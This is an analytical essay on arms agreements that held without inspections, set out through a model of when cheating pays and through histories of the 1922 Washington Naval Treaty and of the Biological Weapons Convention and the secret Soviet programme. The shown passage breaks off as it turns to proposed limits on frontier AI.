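# Guarantors and trust in place of verification: arms agreements, settlements and proposed limits on frontier AI

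## How an agreement can hold without inspections

In arms control agreements and peace settlements, each side gives up something it could use against the other, such as warships, missiles or occupied land. Weapons are expensive and wars more so, so two rivals are often both better off if they both show restraint. But each may do better still if it cheats while the other complies, and a government that expects its rival to cheat will refuse to sign, or sign and cheat as well. Inspection is the best-known remedy, but many agreements have had no inspectors, and some of these lasted for decades. They relied on what each side could see from outside, on another power's promise to step in, on withdrawal by stages, or on each side's belief that the other would keep its word.

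### Verification and its substitutes

*Verification* means agreed procedures, such as inspections or exchanges of data with checks, that one party uses to establish whether another complies. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases and destruction sites. A panel of government experts used the term more broadly in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), counting any collection and analysis of information that serves a judgement on compliance, which could include espionage. A later United Nations paper on weapons in outer space describes verification as an agreed process, and this narrower sense is more useful for the cases below. An *unverified agreement*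 is one that gives no party or outside body a right to check compliance, though states may still watch one another.

States watch each other with *national means*, which are their own satellites, seismographs and intelligence services. These work without help from the state being watched. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists three early US–Soviet agreements that relied on national means alone: the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and SALT I, also of 1972. SALT I stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Most of these launchers were fixed silos, which satellites could count.

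A *guarantor* is a state, either outside the agreement or more powerful than its weaker party, that promises to act if somebody breaks the terms. Britain took that role at Locarno in 1925, when it promised to come to France's aid if Germany attacked. The wording of such promises matters because a *security guarantee* includes a duty to defend, as Locarno did, while a *security assurance* is only a promise to respect a state's security or to consult about it. The United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine assurances of this kind in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994.

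*Phased withdrawal* is the removal of forces or weapons in stages, each with a date or a condition. Israel left the Sinai peninsula this way between 1974 and 1982. (A state's departure from a treaty is called *exit*.) *Reciprocal pledges* are separate announcements of restraint that each side makes without a treaty, expecting the other to do the same. In the autumn of 1991, for instance, the US and Soviet presidents each announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons.

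### Why states forgo inspection

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that honest states, as well as those with something to hide, have reason to refuse inspectors, because the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Their model has two states, one that may arm and another that watches it and can respond with an arms race or a war. More access makes the watching state more likely to catch a breach, but also helps it do better in a fight. The access must therefore be wide enough to deter cheating, but narrow enough that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learnt. If deterrence requires more access than the arming state can safely give, no deal with inspectors is possible. If inspections did not expose secrets,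 the arming state could allow full access without weakening itself, and the two could reach a deal however tempting the weapon.

Their most striking case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, so any serious inspection had to include it. Meanwhile the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington misread the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the war of 2003.

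Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American industry. The second round produced a more modest arrangement, with access to one production plant and a sensor that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected and judged the risk to their secrets small enough to accept.

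Coe and Vaynman's evidence mostly shows what officials feared, and it is thinner on the Soviet side, where fewer internal discussions are open to historians. It also does not settle how much certainty a government should want. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Inspections had a real technical purpose, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that called for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman hold that such domestic quarrels are bitter only because secrecy keeps governments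 from granting the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. They may well be right about where the doubt comes from, but their explanation does not establish how much doubt is too much.

The technology also affects how sharp the trade-off is. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, on whose work Daley draws, identify two properties. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, the observer has to see more. The second is *integration*, or how deeply the technology reaches into civilian industry and the armed forces. When integration is deep, whatever the observer sees reveals more.

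Long-range missiles in silos are easy to identify, and inspecting them reveals little else, because they are large and fixed and have few other uses. Nuclear technology is harder to identify because the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and an outsider has to look inside to know which. But the nuclear industry is separate from most of the economy and most of the army, so inspectors learn little beyond what they came for, and many states have let them in. Outsiders can recognise a battleship without visiting a naval shipyard, where an inspection would give away a great deal.

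Agreements have the worst prospects when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. By the late 1970s, spacecraft presented almost as much difficulty. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the Shuttle harmless, and the talks ended without an agreement.

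### When cheating pays

A government tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain before the other side is sure against what it would lose afterwards. In symbols, cheating pays when

*g* × *D* > *p* × (*L* + *q* × *G*)

where

- *g* is the gain per month from the breach;
- *D* is the *detection lag*, the number of months between the start of the breach and the moment the other side is sure of it;
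- *p* is the chance that the other side catches the breach at all;
- *L* is the loss that the other side then inflicts, including the end of its own restraint;
- *G* is the further penalty that a guarantor has promised, and *q* is the probability that the guarantor acts.

Cheating is worthwhile when the gain per month times the months before detection exceeds the chance of discovery times the loss that follows. A guarantor's penalty must be multiplied by the probability that the guarantor acts. This roughly resembles a condition that Coe and Vaynman derive for deals without inspectors. In their version, the tempted state compares the expected advantage of a new weapon, minus the cost of building it, with the benefits of the deal. It loses those benefits if the side watching it spots the work in progress, and also if the work succeeds, because the finished weapon soon becomes known.

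The rough version leaves out a good deal. Gains seldom arrive evenly each month, since a bomb is worth little until it is finished. In such cases the *breakout time* is what counts, meaning the time a violator needs to turn a breach into a significant advantage. If the breakout time is shorter than the detection lag, the other side learns of the breach too late to do much about it, and *L* shrinks. A breach that nobody discovers also keeps producing gains after *D* months, so the inequality understates the temptation where *p* is low. Leaders have to estimate all six quantities, and they may do so badly.

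### What each substitute changes

Visibility raises *p* and shortens *D*. Coe and Vaynman conclude that rivals will make a deal without inspectors if and only if national means of monitoring are good enough, given how tempting it is to cheat. They argue that a proposed US–Soviet missile freeze failed in 1964 and the similar SALT I succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved in between. The rockets had also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its missiles, but by about 1970 the missiles stood in silos and the space launchers looked different. Both changes made the missiles easier to monitor, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

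When an agreement relies on visibility, negotiators end up limiting what they can see, which may not be what they most fear. SALT I capped launchers but not warheads. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, counts this among the most glaring lapses of the period, because a missile could carry several independently aimed warheads and the number of deliverable weapons grew enormously under the cap.

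Staging mainly reduces *g*. If each side makes its concessions in stages, a state that cheats during one stage gains only that stage's concession, and the other side can withhold the rest, which adds to *L*. Each completed stage is also some evidence of good faith, although a patient cheat would complete the early stages too. The protection runs out towards the end, when the side that has withdrawn has nothing left to withhold. The concessions may also differ in how easily they can be reversed. An army that has pulled back can return in days, whereas destroyed missiles must be rebuilt, so an exchange that looks equal on paper may leave one side far more exposed.

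The loss term can be no larger than the loss the injured party is willing to impose. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House, views the record more favourably. He argues that verification let the United States detect Russian violations in time, and that the US ability to respond helped keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage. If he is right, hesitation did limited harm in those cases, but it would do much more where *g* is large and the breakout time is short.

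A guarantor adds *G*, but the discount *q* usually matters more than the size of the threat. That discount depends on the guarantor's means as well as its will. In the early 1930s British ministers resisted inspection of their own forces partly because it would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", giving France reason to doubt that Britain could honour Locarno. In this case, verification would have weakened the guarantee. An assurance is weaker from the outset, because a state that promises only respect or consultation adds little to *G*, whatever the value of *q*.

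An outside power can also monitor compliance, in which case it affects *p* and *D* as well. In principle, it could see everything and report only whether the parties comply, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman doubt that this is easy in practice, because both sides would have to trust the outsider to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out of its team.

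Where both sides would prefer that neither had the weapon, *g* is small from the start, and *L* is large because a side that cheats loses the other's restraint. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think states comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, whatever an agreement's legal status, and cite a study of 48 wars by James Morrow that reached the same conclusion. For example, the United States never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, but according to Mayhew and colleagues, each government agreed to observe its limits as long as the other did, an arrangement that lasted until relations soured in the mid-1980s. Wolfsthal finds a shared aim behind the Cold War agreements generally: a balance in which neither side had reason to use nuclear weapons first.

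Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, denies that the United States and its rivals have any such common ground, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. As stated, this argument would also rule out the 1972 limits on missile defence, which the Soviet Union accepted even though it had no wish to preserve an American order. Rivals who disagree about nearly everything can still both dislike the cost of a particular arms race.

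This kind of restraint can also end by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre recount that early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. The two enemies had no channel for telling an accident from a breach. The SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile agreements also lacked inspectors, but they gave each side a standing forum for raising questions about the other's compliance.

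The following cases range from battleships to troop withdrawals. Each relied on one or more of these substitutes because inspection was absent, weak or carried out by an outside state. The cases include failures because successes alone could not show which conditions mattered.

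## The Washington Naval Treaty: limits on battleships without inspectors, 1922–1936

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. All five had fought on the winning side in the First World War, but the American, British and Japanese navies had since begun to plan or build large new battleships with one another in mind. The treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936 without inspectors or a guarantor. It relied on the ships being hard to hide and on each government preferring the limits to an arms race.

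### The bargain

The main limits fell on *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and the unit was *displacement*, or the weight of the ship in tons. The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from the series Foreign Relations of the United States, gives each power these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships kept in 1922 |
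|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The treaty set a capital-ship ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain started with more ships, many of them old, and would come down to the American total as it replaced them.

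No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore over 16 inches. A carrier could reach 27,000 tons, and each power could also build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. All other warships had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build any number of them.

These weights were *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship with its full crew, guns and ammunition but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A ship at sea carries fuel, so it hardly ever floats at its treaty weight, and an observer on the quay cannot read that weight from the waterline.

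The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing drastic cuts. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), which takes its figures from a study by the historians Burns and Urquidi, the United States would give up 30 ships, half of them still under construction, totalling 846,000 tons. Britain would give up 23 ships totalling 583,000 tons, and Japan 25 ships, eight of them existing only as plans, totalling 449,000 tons. Bargaining reduced the American share to 771,000 tons. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and in return the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two.

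Each navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the condemned ships useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless, and either the side armour or the engines. It then had another year to sink them or break them up, though each power could convert one ship into a target instead. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so the final deadline fell in February 1925. The US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* in November 1924, and Japan scuttled the hull of the *Tosa* days before the deadline. With a few listed exceptions, no power could begin a new capital ship until November 1931.

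Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage partly because Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa and several island chains. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. A fleet loses much of its strength far from a defended base, so the freeze left Japan better placed in its own waters than the ratio suggested. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that limits would shrink the American fleet.

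The treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice. Notice from any one power would end the treaty for all five, and they would then have to hold a conference within a year. A power that thought its security had changed could also call for an earlier conference, and a power at war could suspend most of its obligations.

### What stood in for inspectors

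The treaty contains no inspection clause and does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that the negotiators thought they could manage without one, since a battleship is big enough to recognize from outside a shipyard and inspectors inside could have seen other naval secrets.

Building time mattered as much as size. The replacement rules let a navy lay the keel of a new ship three years before the old one was due for replacement, and Italy's schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, allowed four years from keel to completion. A government that learnt of an illegal battleship in its first year would still have two or three years to begin its own. Detecting a violation took less time than completing it, at least when the violation was a whole ship.

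The powers also had to tell one another when they authorised, laid down and completed each replacement, and to declare its tonnage, length, beam and draught. The treaty provided no checks on these declarations, but a false one had to be consistent with whatever naval attachés and newspapers could find out. According to an article by Mark Munson, a US Navy officer, for the maritime security forum CIMSEC, American attachés in Tokyo around the time of the conference relied heavily on open sources, including the English- and Japanese-language press and the Japanese navy's own professional journals. Naval budgets were another clue, since battleships were among the largest items a government could buy. Between 1929 and 1931, British code-breakers also added some 300 decrypted diplomatic messages a month to their files, including messages from Japan, Italy, France and the United States.

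Outsiders could count battleships from the day work began, but they could not measure their displacement. *Sea Terror*, an October 1934 cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, relayed a report from the naval correspondent of *The Times* that Italy would lay down the battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* the next day. He gave their size as 35,000 tons, the treaty maximum, and their guns as 16-inch. The names and timing were right, but the finished ships carried 15-inch guns and displaced more than 40,000 tons.

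### Where the powers complied and where they cheated

The three largest navies laid down no capital ships before 1937, apart from the two that the treaty allowed Britain. Most of the cheating was on the weight of individual ships, and cruisers are the clearest example.

Italy's four *Zara*-class cruisers displaced between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, 13 to 17 per cent over the limit. Japan's *Myōkō* class displaced about 11,600 tons. The first American cruisers designed under the treaty, the *Pensacola* class, displaced only 9,100 tons. The extra weight allowed the Italian ships better protection, with a side armour belt 150 millimetres thick, compared with 64 to 102 millimetres on the American ships.

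The *Gorizia*, one of the four Italian ships, gives a rough measure of how long detection took. According to Warships Research's *Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia under repair in November 1941* (2024), the builders laid her down in March 1930 and she entered service on the last day of 1931. By the usual account, an explosion of aviation fuel damaged her in August 1936 and she put into Gibraltar for repairs, where British staff could examine the hull in dock and work out that she was well over 10,000 tons. This opportunity came more than six years after the keel-laying, and only because of an accident. The treaty had four months left to run, so Britain could do little to retaliate by abandoning its own limits.

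In the inequality's terms, the lag was very long but the gain was small. Thicker armour made a cruiser better, but a few such cruisers could not overturn the balance between fleets as an undeclared squadron of battleships might have done. The absence of inspectors left the other powers at a small but real disadvantage, and the major limits still held.

The United States also stretched the rules. It declared its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, although they weighed about 36,000, and justified the difference by a clause that allowed existing ships up to 3,000 tons of added protection against air and submarine attack. It is very doubtful that the clause covered battlecruiser hulls still being converted.

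### The race in cruisers and the London treaty of 1930

Lawful building weakened the treaty more than cheating did. The powers had set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls the lack of restrictions on ships below 10,000 tons the most notable gap in the treaty. The largest cruiser allowed soon became the standard design, since a navy that built smaller ones risked having them meet a bigger ship. Japan laid down the *Myōkō*, with ten 8-inch guns, in October 1924, fourteen months after the treaty took effect. The American *Pensacola*, begun two years later, also had ten.

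A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers. The five powers then extended the building holiday, which was about to end, by giving up their right to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. They did so in the first article of the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on smaller warships. They capped cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, set totals for lighter cruisers and destroyers, and allowed each country 52,700 tons of submarines.

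France and Italy stayed out of these new limits. The other three countries therefore added an escape clause that let any of them exceed its total if new construction by a country outside the limits threatened its security. The new limits closed the gap in the Washington treaty for these three navies, but their restraint now depended on what France and Italy built.

### Japan leaves by the rules

By 1934 the Japanese government no longer accepted a lower ratio. Papers Past's *No Ratios* reports that in November its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan wanted a common upper limit for all navies and would give notice to end the treaty. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German chronicle of treaties, prints the text of the notice, which cites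 Article XXIII and the date of expiry.

In the note accompanying Japan's notice to end the treaty, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. He denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement" and promised to seek a new agreement. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called this disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy, because the conference that the treaty already required could have negotiated lower limits. It also argued that the notice changed little, because everyone had long expected it.

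Nobody disputed that Japan was within its rights. Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. A U.S. State Department telegram from the same weeks argued against punishing Japan for something it had a legal right to do, and observed that the illegal act had been its violation of the Nine-Power Treaty. That treaty, also produced by the Washington conference, committed its members to respect China's independence and territory. Japan had broken it by seizing Manchuria in 1931.

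The notice period gave the others time to prepare. Two years is less than it took to build a battleship, but it is long enough to design one, find the money and reserve a slipway. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. Japan began the *Yamato*, far above the old 35,000-ton limit, that November. (For an agreement on AI, where the relevant construction is faster, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months.)

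### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the treaty worked for as long as its political basis lasted. Costlow (2022) writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the prospects for arms control looked slight before the conference, and that several factors together then led the naval powers to agree. The limits saved all of them money, and Katō could defend them in Tokyo as good for Japan. After 1931 Japan's aims in China conflicted with the settlement. The naval limits ended after the rest of it broke down, though slowly and with proper notice. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) cites the naval historian John Jordan's similar finding that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well, but Jordan's book stops in 1930, before the hardest years.

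Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, takes the opposing view that such treaties restrain the countries that comply and help those that want to overturn the existing order. She applies this argument to a century of agreements, including this one. In her view, democracies keep to a treaty's spirit as well as its letter, while authoritarian states ignore terms they find inconvenient.

Her evidence on the Washington treaty is weak. She writes that Japan and Germany soon built well over the permitted tonnage and suffered very little for it, but she cites no source. Germany was not a party to the treaty, and its limits came from the Treaty of Versailles and later from a naval agreement with Britain. Her claim fits Japan's cruisers, but Japan laid down no battleship while the treaty was in force.

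The cases Dodge does document are German, and they support her better on detection. The battleship *Bismarck*, officially 35,000 tons, displaced 41,700. When doubts arose in London, the Admiralty's director of plans replied that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The British accepted the true figure only after the Soviet navy passed on its own estimate, six years after construction began and seventeen months after the British had sunk the ship. Without access to the hull, a foreign navy could be wrong about a ship's weight for years, and officials who had negotiated the limits had little wish to look harder. The cases of the *Gorizia* and the *Littorio* support the same conclusion.

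It is less clear that the treaty gave Japan an advantage over the United States. By Hughes's figures the Americans gave up the most tonnage, about 45 per cent of the total, but they also had the industry to outbuild Japan if the arms race had continued. The 5:3 ratio may have left Japan better off than open competition would have, and the Japanese naval officers who resented it were perhaps comparing it with parity, which Japan was never offered. Dodge quotes the strategist William Van Cleave as saying that democracies limit their arms through budgets and public opinion even without an agreement. If he is right, some of the American weakness that she blames on treaties would have occurred anyway.

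The freeze on Pacific bases best supports her view because it kept the United States from fortifying islands that lay in Japan's path. But it expired with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936, and in 1939, with Japan two years into a full-scale war in China, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for work on the harbour at Guam.

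## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The naval powers managed without inspectors because outsiders could count battleships, but nobody can tell from outside a building what is growing in its fermenters. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union nevertheless signed a treaty that banned biological weapons without giving anyone the right to inspect facilities. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme into the largest in history, and Western governments took more than a decade to be sure of it.

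### The ban and its two remedies

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975 and has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, although many states had reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

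The convention defines a violation by purpose, not by a list of forbidden germs or a limit in grams. Specialists call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the convention is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify drying tonnes of it.

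This definition has lasted well because it covers germs not yet discovered. But it makes a breach hard to prove, because the proof depends largely on how a government intends to use its laboratories, and satellite images can't show intent.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Biological Weapons Convention*, sets out two remedies for a state that suspects another of cheating. Under Article V it can ask for consultations. Under Article VI it can ask the Security Council to investigate, and all parties to the convention promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked an inquiry into itself.

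No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### Why the negotiators did without verification

President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before serious negotiations began, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Washington would therefore give up almost nothing by signing a treaty, and a treaty might discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

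Britain's draft treaty of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate one on biological weapons. The Americans and Soviets presented matching drafts that August, without the British provision for investigations. Moscow had long treated inspection on its territory as legalised spying, and there would probably have been no treaty if Western officials had insisted on inspectors. Those officials also doubted that inspectors would be much use, because ordinary laboratories and vaccine plants can do much of the work of making biological weapons.

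In effect, they assumed that *g*, the gain from cheating in the earlier inequality, was close to zero. This was defensible in 1969, but biologists learnt to splice genes between organisms in the early 1970s, just as the treaty was opening for signature. Some Soviet scientists saw the military possibilities at once.

The negotiators also paid little attention to *L*, the loss a cheat would suffer. The United States had given up biological weapons because it did not want them, so any threat to resume making them would have done little to deter cheating.

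### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. By 1972 its Ministry of Defence had laboratories at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Around the time the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that molecular biology could produce better weapons, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation whose official business was vaccines and medicines.

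The cover was convincing because part of it was true. Biopreparat did make medical products, and its planners gave each secret project an open purpose that could account for its buildings and equipment. Many junior scientists knew only the open purpose. The military decided what it needed, and Biopreparat's institutes did much of the research. The institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria such as the one that causes plague, and Vector, in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. An institute in Leningrad studied how to turn cultures into particles that would survive in the air.

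At its peak in the 1980s the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites, about half of them under Biopreparat. These figures are approximate and come largely from defectors. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan before becoming Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said that the plant could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year in wartime. Because such plants could stand ready for an order to begin production, the breakout time was a matter of months, and there was less need to store large amounts of material that would decay.

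Distrust may help explain why the Soviet Union took such a risk over weapons that the Americans thought nearly useless. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed that American work continued in secret. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow false hints of a hidden programme. If he was right, the United States had damaged the trust on which an unverified treaty depended. But the deception probably did not cause the Soviet programme, which was already decades old and had powerful supporters in the army.

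### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern districts of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, probably on 2 April. Alibek heard from colleagues that workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine's exhaust and that the next shift had started the machine without a replacement. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

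The meat story was false but believable, because anthrax infects livestock in the region and people can catch it by eating infected meat. In March 1980, during the first conference to review the convention, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow repeated the story. Washington never took the case to the Security Council. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to audiences in the United States, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

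Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from the autopsies, and it showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson then led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 and mapped where the patients had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19, and sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Outside doctors with access to the wards in 1979 could probably have reached the same conclusion within weeks.

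### Fourteen years to be sure

Western governments had suspicions almost from the start, but these hardened very slowly:

| Date | What happened | Years since the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | The American press reports that satellites have seen suspicious new construction at Soviet sites | 0 |
| March 1980 | Washington asks Moscow about Sverdlovsk | 5 |
| January 1984 | The Reagan administration formally accuses the Soviet Union of a breach | 9 |
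| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, head of the Leningrad institute, defects to Britain | 14½ |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits that the programme existed | 17 |

The detection lag was therefore about fourteen and a half years if it ended with Pasechnik's defection, and seventeen if it ended with the admission. Some officials in Washington had felt sure of the violation by 1984 but could not convince others. They had weakened their case by also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia. Several scientists thought the alleged poison, known as yellow rain, looked like the droppings of wild bees.

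Pasechnik described Biopreparat as an insider. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and the US president, George H. W. Bush, raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 but kept it private because they wanted his help on German unification and nuclear arms cuts. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and denied any offensive work, but the visitors saw chambers for testing aerosols with explosives and left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth.

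Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the 1979 outbreak. In early 1992, as president of Russia, he acknowledged the programme to the Americans and the British, and in April he ordered an end to offensive work. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Alibek left for the United States the same year and gave a much fuller account of the programme than the Russian government ever has.

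### Three attempts at repair

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a *trilateral process* of visits to one another's sites. Visitors could go to civilian biological sites, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military laboratories would follow once the three countries had agreed on rules. Western teams visited several Russian plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including property owned by the American drug company Pfizer.

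The process broke down over the military laboratories. Russia wanted strictly equal access, including to American military facilities abroad, and Western officials suspected it of making these demands to keep them out of Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. American drug companies disliked having Russian visitors, and both Western governments had more urgent business with Moscow, such as securing its nuclear weapons. The visits had ended by the mid-1990s, and no foreign team has inspected the three military sites.

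A second remedy began earlier, in 1986, when the members agreed to exchange *confidence-building measures*, which are annual declarations of laboratories, outbreaks and, since 1991, past weapons programmes. Nobody checks the declarations, and there is no penalty for failing to send one. In most years since 1987 fewer than half the members have sent one, and the share rose to only a little over half in the 2020s. The Soviet Union sent declarations, but its early ones left out its offensive work.

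The most ambitious attempt was a protocol with legally binding inspections, which members negotiated from 1995 to 2001. States would have declared their most relevant sites, including those for defence against biological weapons. An international organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and could have investigated suspicious ones at a member's request. By early 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had drafted a compromise text of about 200 pages.

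On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not catch cheats, who would leave their secret sites off the list of declared sites, but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. He also thought it threatened export controls. European governments agreed that the protocol could not prove compliance, but thought its declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give states a way to settle doubts.

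Other countries also had objections. Iran, China, Cuba and several developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological equipment. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which Western governments feared would weaken the purpose-based ban. Some of these governments may have been relieved that the United States refused first.

The American objection follows the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the United States had no known offensive programme to hide. The objection is strongest against routine visits, since a careful cheat would keep weapons work away from a declared site. It is weaker against investigations on request, which could have followed up the reports from Sverdlovsk in 1980 and Pasechnik's in 1989.

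### The working group and the American AI proposal

The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Russia's accusations about Ukraine were among the events that prompted this.

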